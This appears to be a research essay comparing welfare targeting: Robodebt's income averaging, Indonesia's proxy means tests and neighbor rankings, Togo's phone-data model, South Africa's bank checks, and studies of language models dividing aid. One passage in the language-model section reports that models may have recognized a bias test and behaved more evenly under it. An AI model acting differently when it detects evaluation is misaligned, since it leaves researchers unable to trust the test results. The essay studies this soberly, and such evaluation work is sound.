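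Among recipients of youth payments who had any income, fewer than 3 percent had a stable income throughout the financial year. The share was about 5 percent for Austudy, a student payment, and for Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit. For parenting payments it was 5 to 10 percent. Of those whose income was not stable, more than 80 percent had periods when it was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

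Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, another 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. She claimed Austudy only for the second six months, but DHS spread her wages over the whole year.

These figures show that the method's main assumption was wrong for nearly everyone it covered, but not that more than 90 percent of the debts were false. A person with irregular earnings may also have declared too little, and averaging over a short job is less likely to mislead than averaging over a year. According to ANU Reporter, Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017.

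### From checking files to demanding payslips

For years before Robodebt, Centrelink compared its records with tax data and treated a difference as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large differences and a high likelihood of overpayment. They read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, they required the employer to give more exact payment details. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, and the recipient often agreed that the average matched their real income.

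Under Robodebt, DHS treated the employer's total as sufficient evidence of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. DHS first planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old pace of 20,000 a year, this would have taken about 43 years, so the plan depended on removing most of the human work. Officials also seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of differences in reported income were debts. The Royal Commission pointed out that a difference need not mean an overpayment, and that the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money.

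As with proof of work hours under Medicaid, the burden fell on people whose records the computer could not reconcile. But under Robodebt, Centrelink asked for payslips up to five years old, though its website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help. Some recipients did not want to ask a former boss, because they had parted on bad terms or were embarrassed to reveal they had been on benefits. DHS left the compliance division's phone number off its letters to make people respond online.

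Only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had reason to expect that many would not respond. DHS nevertheless launched the online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the system, had debts based on averaging.

### Courts, refunds and settlements

News reports about false debts appeared in December 2016, and by January they included an account of a young man's suicide. The scheme continued for almost three more years. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, canceled some debts because averaging could not prove the money was owed. DHS corrected those cases but kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

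Amato and Madeleine Masterton took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt as zero in the hope of ending her case without a ruling. On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop relying on income averaging alone. Shortly afterward, it settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totaling $1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for a further $112 million on the day the trial was due to start. The lawyers later reopened that settlement because it had not accounted for evidence the Royal Commission uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved an additional $548.5 million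 in June 2026, including $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. By this count, the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, though ministers had expected the 2015 package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

In September 2026, parliament passed a law exempting the new payments from tax and income tests, so they will not reduce anyone's benefits. The money is due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that funded the lawsuit has gone to an appeals court over its share, according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

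### Whom the rule was aimed at

Among benefit recipients, Robodebt did not follow public sympathy. Someone who earned nothing during the year had no wages for the scheme to average, while someone who took casual shifts whenever he could was at high risk of a false debt. Respondents in the vignette experiments would have favored the casual worker for his effort. Whiteford notes that parliament had changed the benefit rules more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work, so the scheme fell hardest on people who had done the work the government encouraged.

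About three-quarters of those affected were on Newstart or Youth Allowance, and the public tends to be less generous to young and unemployed people. But people on these payments often combine benefits with irregular work, which is enough to explain their large share. The harm also reached groups the public considers highly deserving. Head (2023), in *Australian Robodebt inquiry covers up political responsibility for systemic cruelty*, an article on a socialist website, notes that the Royal Commission documented the treatment of disabled workers and old-age pensioners.

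More plausibly, the scheme encoded a judgment about benefit recipients as a group, compared with other people who might owe the government money. A government can apply the same rule to everyone on benefits and still act on a low opinion of them if it would not apply that rule to anyone else. The deservingness cue is then receiving welfare, which does not appear in the formula because everyone whose record enters the system has received it.

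The burden of proof can express a similar judgment. When officials must prove a debt, they accept the recipient's declaration until they have evidence against it. Robodebt gave more weight to an average than to what people had declared at the time. The 10 percent penalty went further, because the law allowed it only if the recipient had failed to report a change in income. Internal legal advice assumed that any debt produced by averaging proved such a failure, much as Dutch officials inferred intent from the size of a debt. Holmes calls this "an extraordinary assumption". The assumption resembles the public's control criterion, except that nobody had checked whether the person was to blame.

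Stuart Robert, the minister in charge of DHS in 2019, used similar reasoning in public. According to North Coast Voices, a blog that quotes the Royal Commission's report, he claimed that 99.2 percent of the debts were correct. In one interview, he applied this figure to the 80 percent of cases in which recipients could not explain the difference in their records, which meant he was treating a missing payslip as confirmation of a debt. Robert also told the Royal Commission that his "strong personal view" had been that averaging led to wrong debts.

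### What ministers said

In January 2015, Scott Morrison, the new minister for social services and later prime minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". He said Australians would not tolerate people who "rort", or cheat, the system. The government called its budget package "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments" and combined the income checks with a fraud task force that included federal police officers. Officials and ministers often mentioned the checks and the task force together, which Holmes thinks was no coincidence.

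Holmes reports that the evidence showed welfare fraud to be "miniscule". She calls anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism" and says politicians on both sides have long used it. The gap between this evidence and the ministers' warnings suggests the ministers were appealing to a stereotype. However, the income checks looked for overpayments, which could be common even if fraud was very rare, because people with irregular wages can easily declare the wrong amount by mistake.

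Holmes writes that in early 2017 ministers claimed to be recovering taxpayers' money "from the undeserving". The phrase is her summary of their position, not a quotation, although critics often point out that ministers spoke of the "undeserving". Ministers made those statements after officials had designed the scheme, so they are better evidence of how ministers defended it than of why it existed. Morrison's remark also came too late to have inspired the idea, because in late 2014 DHS had already raised it with the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy. Officials may still have learned from his remark what kind of proposal he would welcome.

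In *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, Shah argues that a political culture of scapegoating recipients led to the scheme. This could be true even if no official wrote a harsh view of claimants into a rule. Ministers who are used to hearing that recipients cheat may not ask why a computer system flags so many of them.

### Savings and silence

The rival explanation is that the government wanted money and officials hid a legal problem to get it. When the governing coalition took power in 2013, controlling the budget was second on its list of priorities. In July 2014, a minister proposed a committee to improve recovery of debts owed by the public, not only by benefit recipients. DHS expected the first 866,857 reviews to bring in $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 each. The missing phone number, the online forms and the use of averages all made reviews cheaper.

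Lawyers at DSS warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that Morrison approved for development in February 2015 said that new legislation would be needed. By March, officials had rewritten it to say that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would not change. The rewritten version did not mention averaging.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people the Royal Commission referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior DHS official, misled colleagues at DSS in 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that he always knew averaging would be central to the scheme but told them it would not be part of it. The investigators were not satisfied that he meant to mislead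 the cabinet committee, since colleagues may have persuaded him that no new law was needed. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, misled the national ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving out the 2014 legal advice. Neither will face prosecution, because much of the evidence is not admissible in a criminal trial.

The investigation cleared the other four, including Morrison. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the investigation found that he didn't realize the departments' advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the findings support his evidence that averaging was a long-standing practice. Officers had used averaging before, as he says, but they had not applied it automatically to everyone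 who failed to supply better information.

The ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers then cited it whenever anyone questioned the scheme. In August 2018, a law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or had it completed. These episodes explain how an unlawful scheme could last so long even if officials did not have a low opinion of claimants. The officials may have been protecting their ministers and their own careers.

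Holmes also thinks Parliament and the public would have opposed a law allowing averaging, because it would have changed people's past entitlements. If so, the officials were not carrying out a judgment the public shared. Many voters may dislike welfare cheats and still object to charging an honest person for wages she earned after leaving benefits.

The evidence best supports savings as the main motive for the design, with distrust of claimants making it easier to approve and then to defend. The wish to save money does not explain why the government sought savings from benefit recipients in particular. They had little money for lawyers, and ministers could expect limited sympathy for people accused of taking too much. Nor do savings fully explain the scheme's later years. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, and it became clear the promised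 savings would never arrive.

### Which documents could settle it

The most useful evidence would be papers that compared Robodebt with other ways of saving money, and these may already be among the more than 958,000 documents the Royal Commission obtained. If officials ranked the options by expected revenue per hour of staff time and benefit recipients ranked first, the savings would be enough to explain the choice. If they rejected a more profitable plan to pursue another group because voters would find it unfair, but assumed nobody would object to pursuing people on welfare, that would be strong evidence of a judgment about who is deserving.

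Records of any exemptions would also help distinguish concern about hardship from judgments about who deserves help. Officials might have exempted people because they could not cope with the process, or exempted old people because the public likes them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency clearly document such exclusions in future.

The Royal Commission also recommended that agencies record the assumptions behind their savings estimates. An estimate that counted unanswered letters as revenue would show that officials expected to make money from people who didn't reply. One based on a prediction of widespread lying, despite evidence that fraud was rare, would point to distrust. Records of how much each debt cost to collect would also help, because the commission could not say how many debts were too small to be worth recovering. If officials kept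 pursuing debts they knew would lose money, it would be hard to explain this as an effort to save money. Holmes wanted the government to stop withholding papers merely because they were cabinet documents, which would make it easier for others to look for such evidence.

### Did taxpayers get the same treatment?

A reversed burden of proof does not by itself show contempt for people on welfare, because Australian taxpayers face some similar demands. The tax office can estimate the income of someone who does not file a return, and a taxpayer who disputes an assessment has to prove it wrong. But parliament gave the tax office these powers openly, and taxpayers know they have to keep records for years. Robodebt had no such legal basis, and recipients had thrown away payslips with the agency's approval.

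The evidence from the rules on old debts is also mixed. In 2016, parliament removed a six-year limit on going to court to recover welfare debts. The Royal Commission recommended restoring it because it saw no reason to put benefit recipients "on any different footing from other debtors". Yet the tax office has also pursued very old debts. Kayis-Kumar's *Navigating old tax debts (and relief options) in the wake of "Robotax"* describes people learning of tax debts that were decades old, under a program that could eventually collect $15 billion.

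The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had put these debts on hold because collecting them was not worth the cost. Government auditors then found that leaving them out of refund calculations was unlawful, and the ATO began sending letters. After complaints, it stopped acting on all debts it had put on hold before 2017, according to its *Statement on debts on hold program* (2024). The government proposed a law that would let the ATO leave some of these debts alone. For newer debts, the ATO's *Debts on hold* says no interest will be charged for six months after a debt reappears in someone's account. But about 7,000 people who had paid after receiving a letter did not get their money back, according to Accounting Times' *Government unfairly refuses to refund on hold debts paid to ATO*.

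The government therefore backed down over old tax debts that may have been legally owed, whereas it had defended false welfare debts for almost three years. This is the best evidence that it treated the two groups differently, but it is weakened because the tax office paused its program after the Royal Commission had reported, when any minister would have feared a second Robodebt. The same fear may have influenced the tax office in November 2026, when it paused letters to employers about unpaid pension contributions after critics compared them to Robodebt (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*). A fairer comparison would be with the tax office's handling of disputed debts between 2015 and 2019, while Robodebt was running.

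## Cash aid for the poor in Indonesia, Togo and South Africa

Robodebt relied on employers' reports of what people earned. Governments in poorer countries seldom have such reports because most people farm or work informally. A government that wants to give cash to the poor has to estimate who they are, usually with a formula meant to measure only need. People also consider other things when they judge who deserves help, so neighbors may disagree with the formula's choices. Economists tested this in Indonesia by letting a formula choose the recipients in some places and neighbors choose them in others.

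### Scoring a household

A proxy means test estimates how much a household consumes from facts an official can easily check, such as what its walls are made of. Analysts use a survey of some households' spending to give each fact a weight based on how it relates to spending. Officials then collect the same facts from every household and add up the weights. The method assumes that families can hide their income more easily than the physical features of their homes.

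*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) describes an Indonesian test that used 49 facts about housing, possessions, family members, schooling and work, with a separate formula for each district. The score is the natural logarithm of monthly consumption per person. The example below uses some of the paper's weights for the city of Makassar and assumes that the household's other facts cancel out.

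| Fact about the household | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | | 13.098 |
| Five people | −0.293 × 5 + 0.016 × 25 | −1.065 |
| Private toilet | | 0.140 |
| Cooks with firewood | | 0 |
| Head finished junior high school | | 0.156 |
| No one in the household went further | | 0.170 |
| Score | | 12.499 |

consumption per person = e^12.499 ≈ 268,000 rupiah a month

That was about $27 at the time. If the family cooked with gas, its score would rise by 0.188. This would multiply the estimate by 1.21, to about 324,000 rupiah, and might give the family lower priority for aid than its neighbors.

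The formula uses the sex, schooling and marital status of the head of the household, but only because they help to predict consumption. It does not include the reason a family is poor. If a father falls ill and cannot work, the score hardly changes, because his house still has the same walls and toilet. The weights came from a consumption survey, so officials' suspicions had no obvious way to influence them. Rotterdam's model, by contrast, was trained on the results of investigations.

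Such formulas are not very accurate. The Indonesian ones explained an average of 48 percent of the variation in consumption. In *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025), the figures for nine African countries range from 12 percent in Ethiopia to 50 percent in Burkina Faso. A machine-learning method beat ordinary regression in only four of the nine countries, and the gains were small.

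### Neighbors against the formula

The Indonesian experiment covered one neighborhood in each of 640 villages, with an average of 54 households per neighborhood. The researchers randomly assigned each neighborhood to one of three methods. In 209 neighborhoods, the formula chose who got the money. In 214, residents met and ranked every household. A facilitator hung up a string with one end marked "poorest" and the other "most well-off", held up name cards one at a time and asked where each household belonged. Residents knew that the lowest-ranked households would get the money, but not how many. In the remaining 217, residents ranked every household, and officials then applied the formula to those at the bottom.

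Each chosen household received a one-time payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a laborer's daily wage. The researchers had already surveyed a sample of households about their consumption. They counted it as an error when a household living on less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, got nothing, or when a household above that line got paid.

| | Formula | Neighbors | Both |
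|---|---|---|---|
| All households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Households above the line that got paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Neighborhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Complaints in the suggestion box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The formula was slightly better at finding the poor, though the overall difference is only marginally significant and comes mostly from households near the poverty line. Every method missed about half of the poor. Alatas and colleagues estimated that monthly payments of 100,000 rupiah would cut the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 percent if allocated by the formula, and to 32.0 percent if allocated by the neighbors.

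People were much happier with the neighbors' choices than with the formula's. In a follow-up survey in Central Java, respondents wanted to add an average of 1.5 households to the formula's list but only 0.9 to the neighbors' list. Taking part in the meeting does not explain the difference, because people were just as satisfied in the half of these neighborhoods where only a few local leaders could attend. Households were no happier with the combined method than with the formula alone, even though the combined method also included a meeting, so they seem to have wanted their neighbors to have the final say.

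Resentment of this kind can disrupt a program. In Indonesia's much larger national cash scheme, officials applied a proxy means test to households that neighborhood leaders had listed. After protests about who was on the final lists, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

### What the neighbors counted

The neighbors' rankings contained information about consumption that the formula missed. The neighbors also ranked some households as poorer or richer than others with the same consumption per person. The table shows these differences in percentile points, both when people ranked a few neighbors privately and when they met to decide who got the money.

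| Household | Private rankings | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Headed by a widow | 10.4 poorer | 10.8 poorer |
| Has a disabled member | 4.5 poorer | No clear difference |
| Has a seriously ill member | 3.8 poorer | No clear difference |
| Head has only primary schooling or less | 2.8 poorer | No clear difference |
| Belongs or is related to local leaders | 9.2 richer | 5.1 richer |
| Ethnic minority | 2.4 poorer | 5.1 poorer |
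| Contributes work to community projects | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Spends more on tobacco and alcohol | Slightly poorer | Slightly poorer |

Alatas and colleagues think villagers were judging how well a household could earn a living and cope with misfortune. A widow may eat as well as her neighbors this month but have less to fall back on. This broader idea of need overlaps with the control criterion, since nobody chooses to be widowed or ill. The schooling result may reflect a harsher judgment that an educated person who earns little has only himself to blame, although villagers may also have used schooling as a visible sign of how poor someone was.

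Other familiar cues had no effect or worked in the opposite direction. Minorities did slightly better than their consumption justified, helping with village projects made no difference, and people did not penalize families for spending money on cigarettes. But the facilitators asked who was better off, not who deserved help, so a man who thought his neighbor lazy could still have honestly ranked him as poor. Although the villagers knew that money depended on their answers, the findings are only weak evidence that Indonesians care less than Europeans about effort or belonging.

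Alatas and colleagues also looked for favoritism and found almost none. The error rate was about the same whether only leaders or the whole neighborhood had been invited. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get money from a neighborhood meeting than from the formula. When only leaders attended, the gap shrank to 2.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. But a single payment of $3 was hardly worth cheating for, and leaders might learn to manipulate a permanent program. Fatigue may have been a bigger problem than favoritism, since meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average and errors tended to be more common for households ranked late.

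Here the formula left out a lay judgment, and people liked it less. The government could have deliberately encoded the neighbors' sympathy for widows by giving them extra points. Whether it should have depends on whether the program aimed to raise the consumption of the poor or to help the people their neighbors worried about.

### Phone records in Togo

In April 2020, Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash program for people who could not work because of pandemic lockdowns. It first paid informal workers around the capital, identified by the occupation in their voter registration. The public would probably regard such workers as unlucky, but they were not the poorest people in the country. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the same rule would have missed 78 percent of the poorest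 people in the 100 poorest rural districts, compared with 70 percent for a lottery.

Togo had no register of household incomes or possessions, and officials could not go door to door during the pandemic, so Aiken and her colleagues helped the government and the charity GiveDirectly use another method to choose rural recipients.

1. A machine-learning model estimated the wealth of each area from satellite images, and the government selected the 100 poorest of 397 districts.
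2. Interviewers phoned people who seemed to live there and asked about their households and possessions. The researchers used 8,915 of these interviews to calculate a proxy means score for each person.
3. They trained a second model to predict this score from phone records. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), operators' records of mobile money include the amount of each transfer and the balances of the sender and recipient.
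4. The second model scored other phone users in the same way, and those with the lowest scores could receive payments. The money was enough for about 29 percent of people in the eligible districts.

The phone model missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent. This is a high error rate, but the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59 and 78 percent. The researchers judged who was poor by the proxy means score, an imperfect standard that accounts for only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption. In a simulated national program, with poverty judged by measured consumption instead, the phone model missed 50 percent of the poorest and a proxy means test missed 37 percent. The test would probably do worse in practice, since its weights go out of date.

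The researchers found that the model's errors differed only slightly between men and women and between ethnic groups. But the model could score only people who had used a phone, and in rural areas 33 percent of women owned one, compared with 71 percent of men. Only about 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 28 percent of those who tried never succeeded. A poor woman could therefore miss out on aid without ever being scored.

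Later studies suggest that phone data are a useful substitute when better information is missing. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in Bangladesh and Togo and found proxy means tests the most accurate. Phone data were better value when a program had little money and many households to screen. Surveys can be expensive. In the Indonesian experiment, surveying a neighborhood for the formula cost $146, about three times as much as the payments themselves. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data would do the most good in up to 30 percent of countries' aid programs.

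Results from Afghanistan are similar. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, reports that phone data scored 0.68 at identifying the very poorest households, compared with 0.73 for a measure of possessions and 0.71 for consumption. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen very poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen other household, so guessing would score 0.5.

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) found, in data from four countries, that phone records predict lasting poverty better than temporary hardship. Proxy means tests have the same weakness. Both methods are worst at finding people who have just lost a job or fallen ill, with whom others tend to sympathize. Each country had only one round of surveys, so the researchers could not test whether phone records reveal that someone has recently become poorer. In Togo, using a model or phone records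 that were about 18 months old eliminated most of the method's advantage over choosing whole areas for aid.

### South Africa's bank check

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to about 8 million adults aged 18 to 59. The government introduced it in May 2020 for people without work or other support, and later opened it to people with very low incomes. Applicants now qualify if they have no more than 624 rand a month. An automated system searches government databases for signs of income and checks with banks how much money has reached the applicant's account. The regulations call these checks a "proxy means test", although the system does not estimate consumption from visible facts.

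The social security agency repeats these checks every month. In April 2022, new rules made the bank's answer decisive if it conflicted with the databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* reports that the checks have often excluded people who occasionally get help from friends or relatives.

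Suppose a man earns R800 from a casual job and sends R700 of it to his wife for food. That is their only income, so it comes to R400 each, which is below the limit. The banks report R800 for him and R700 for her, so the agency can refuse them both. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, a check like this can count the same money twice.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. The judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) records that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. The bank check is one possible cause, but the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and required everyone to apply online. The government raised the limit to R624 after another lawsuit.

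Nobody knows exactly how many people the checks wrongly exclude. The campaigners cited a 2021 university estimate of 35 percent, which rested on unemployment records being one to two years out of date. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing they put the databases' error rate at 33 percent and said that 99 percent of applicants' appeals failed. That failure rate doesn't establish that most of the original refusals were correct, because the rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence when they appealed, so someone with an outdated record had little chance of correcting it. The government conceded in court that this process was too narrow.

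Judge Leonard Twala ruled in January 2025 that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorized the bank and database checks. He accepted that public money needs safeguards but said they must be reasonable and fair. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, stop treating gifts and one-off payments as income, and raise the grant and the income limit over time.

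The government appealed. At the hearing on August 25, 2026, its lawyers said that replacing automated checks with human ones for 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis" (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by November 25 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

### Distrust or a limited budget?

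The bank check treats a man who looks for work every day the same as one who has stopped trying, because it does not measure the cues that influence the public. As with Robodebt, any judgment about who deserves help must lie in the decision to apply such a check to this group.

There is strong evidence that money mattered. The government estimated that 18.3 million people could qualify, but its 2024/25 budget covered only about 8 million. The campaigners told the court that the social development department had openly admitted designing barriers to keep the numbers within budget. The Treasury denied that the checks were meant to limit the numbers and said they were there to prevent fraud and mistaken payments. It also warned that expanding the grant as the campaigners wanted could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year.

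Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*, reports that Twala found the system's design had an ulterior purpose of excluding people. That intention could come from a wish to save money as easily as from a low opinion of applicants.

A limited budget is a weaker explanation for why the government uses the bank check only for this grant. It also pays grants to old people, disabled people and families with children, and people can apply for the other means-tested grants in person. The 2022 rules excluded anyone who unreasonably refused a job or education, which is close to the public's effort criterion. When the department presented a draft permanent replacement for the grant in November 2024, Cabinet sent it back and asked for stronger links to employment. Working age may therefore be the cue for judging who deserves help.

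The strict checks may also have an administrative explanation. The government created this grant during a lockdown, when it had to process millions of applications without face-to-face contact, while the older grants already had their own procedures. The evidence best supports a limited budget as the reason for the checks. Doubts about adults who can work may have made it easier to impose the checks on them, but the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Records showing whether the Treasury considered the same bank check for old-age grants and, if so, why it decided against it would be more informative.

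The campaigners' lawyer argued that a government short of money should openly change who qualifies. A lower income limit would still exclude poor people, but voters could see the choice and object to it. The department hopes to send its replacement policy to Cabinet by the end of March 2027, if the court's ruling does not require changes. The policy's rules will include the effort criterion if the links to employment turn out to be conditions, but they need not if the links are offers of training or help with finding a job.

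## Language models asked to divide aid

South Africa's bank check and Indonesia's formula did not factor in why people were poor. A language model can read a claimant's own explanation, so the facts that influence public sympathy can affect its answer even if nobody has coded them as a variable. Researchers can test this by changing one part of an appeal for help and comparing how much the model awards.

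### The same need with different causes

Lukk ran such a test on 14 models from seven companies and published it in July 2026 as FairFund-Bench. After studying patterns in 1.3 million campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, he wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. For each of 15 situations, he wrote five versions of how the person came to need money. He then added names that Americans associate with white, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, which brought the total to 600 appeals. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals, or divided $10,000 among several claimants. Lukk told them to judge by "funding priority" and to answer only with numbers.

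In one of the rent appeals, the claimant has no working car, has lost most of his shifts and is two months behind on rent. One version gives no cause for these problems. The table shows the other four versions and the average gaps across all the appeals when five claimants shared the money.

| Why the claimant has no car | Type of cause | Award compared with the last row |
|---|---|---|
| An accident damaged it | Structural, or outside his control | $1,160 more |
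| He put off having engine trouble checked | His own choice | $691 more |
| He had an accident after drinking, and has started counseling | Stigmatized, with recovery | $795 more |
| He had an accident after drinking | Stigmatized, without recovery | |

An equal split would have given each claimant $2,000. Claimants whose problem had a structural cause got $469 more than those whose own choice had caused it, who in turn got $691 more than claimants with a stigmatized cause and no sign of recovery. These gaps follow the control criterion, and their direction was the same for every model and task, with one negligible exception in the ratings.

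The recovery figure is the least certain. Grok 4.20 gave claimants in recovery $3,508 more than those who were not, several times the bonus any other model gave. Without Grok, the average bonus would be about $590.

Larger models followed the public's order more closely. Lukk scored each model by the average size of these gaps in standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.33 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.30, compared with 0.46 for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the newest models in the test, and companies have released others since. Lukk also switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where he could, so the same models might answer differently with full reasoning.

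No human participants divided money among these appeals, so Lukk can show that the models rank causes of need in the order that surveys would predict, but not whether they are harsher or milder than the public. A model could give a heavy drinker $500 more or $500 less than a typical American would and still rank the causes in the same order.

### Blame or usefulness?

A model can give someone a smaller award without treating them as less deserving. A donor who cared only about results might give less to a person who is still drinking, because the money may do less good. Lukk added an explicit criterion to the instructions for a subset of the appeals. The table shows the gap for the median model.

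| What the models had to go by | Structural cause over own choice | Recovery over no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Funding priority | $165 | $100 |
| Funding priority, by who would benefit most | $280 | $433 |
| Funding priority, by who is most deserving | $381 | $467 |

These claimants also had different situations, which helps explain why the first row is so much lower than the averages above. Asking who would benefit most raised the recovery bonus almost as much as asking who was most deserving. Perhaps the models treat counseling as a sign that the money will be well spent. Expected benefit explains the other gap less well, because a new car helps a worker equally whether an accident or neglect ruined the old one. Asking about deservingness widened that gap most, but asking about benefit widened it too, so the models may not fully separate the two ideas.

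Asking a model to find the "most deserving" applicants, instead of asking about priority, could more than double the penalty for applicants who caused their own problems.

Emotion may also affect the models' answers, as Petersen and his coworkers found with people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models neutral descriptions of hardship, such as a pneumonia patient who needs $225 for home oxygen, and asked whether public assistance should go up, stay the same or go down. Like people, many models recommended more help after the researchers induced a sad mood. An upsetting but irrelevant detail in a case file could conceivably have a similar effect.

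### Names and race

Race affected the models' allocations much less than blame did. When Lukk gave models four identical appeals under names such as Emily Johnson and Aisha Washington, the median model split the money equally every time. The average gap between white claimants and each of the other groups was $36. Grok 4.20 was again the main exception and split the money equally in only about a third of these cases.

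Lukk then disguised the test by giving each name a different story, while balancing names and stories across the whole set of prompts. Equal splits almost disappeared, and the average racial gap rose to $121, about 5 percent of an equal share. The gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102. The models may have recognized the undisguised version as a test of bias, or companies may have trained them on similar examples. Lukk also considers a more charitable explanation, that equal shares are the right answer when appeals differ only in a name.

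The $121 figure averages the size of each model's gap, regardless of which group it favored. Chance differences therefore raise it, especially when the stories vary. The direction of the gap was also inconsistent. Models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than white ones when given one appeal at a time, but ranked Asian claimants slightly lower when given several together.

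The American online workers in Hannan's study likewise ignored race but not criminal records. Companies have worked to remove racial bias from their models but may have paid less attention to blame. When only the cause of need varied, the median model split the money equally in 3 percent of cases, even though this comparison was as easy to spot as the one between names.

A name is also a weak test of the identity criterion. Lukk's appeals signaled identity only through names, so the small racial gaps do not show that a claimant's foreign birth or recent arrival would not affect how a model divides aid.

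### A questionnaire for homeless people

*Street-Level AI*, by Pokharel and colleagues, studies a setting closer to a benefits office than crowdfunding is. It uses real records from homelessness services in St. Louis to compare language models with an official score and with caseworkers' decisions.

American homelessness services have to consider vulnerability when they decide who gets scarce housing. More than a thousand North American communities have used the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire that staff with little training can complete quickly. Staff ask single adults where they sleep, how long ago they last had stable housing and whether they have chronic illnesses. They also ask whether the person has spent a night in jail, misused prescribed painkillers, exchanged sex for money or lost a home because of drinking or drugs.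 A fixed key converts the answers into a score.

The public tends to hold drug use and criminal records against claimants, but the VI-SPDAT treats them as possible signs of vulnerability. The score depends on what people are willing to admit, so someone who hides his drug use out of shame could get a lower priority. Researchers have criticized the tool for racial bias and weak predictions, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "now-disfavored".

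### Choosing between two households

*Street-Level AI* builds its comparison with lay people on the experiment with 458 online workers mentioned earlier, from *Just Resource Allocation?* (Kube, Das and colleagues, 2022). Participants chose which of two households should get transitional housing instead of emergency shelter. They saw facts such as income, disability and the number of children, and some also saw a computer's estimate of each household's risk of becoming homeless again.

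In the last part of the experiment, participants saw only the estimates. Of the 179 who had no instructions about whom to favor, 94 consistently chose the household likely to do better and 67 consistently chose the more vulnerable one. Among these 161 people, 82 of the 126 who had seen such estimates earlier chose the household likely to do better, compared with 12 of the 35 who had not. Just seeing predictions may therefore change what people think the housing is for.

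Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models ten of the same pairs, ten times each. Given only household facts, a model usually gave the same answer each time it saw a pair but followed no clear principle from one pair to the next. People were similarly inconsistent. Given only the risk estimates, each model followed one principle. Seven favored the household likely to do better, but GPT-3.5 chose that household only 6 percent of the time.

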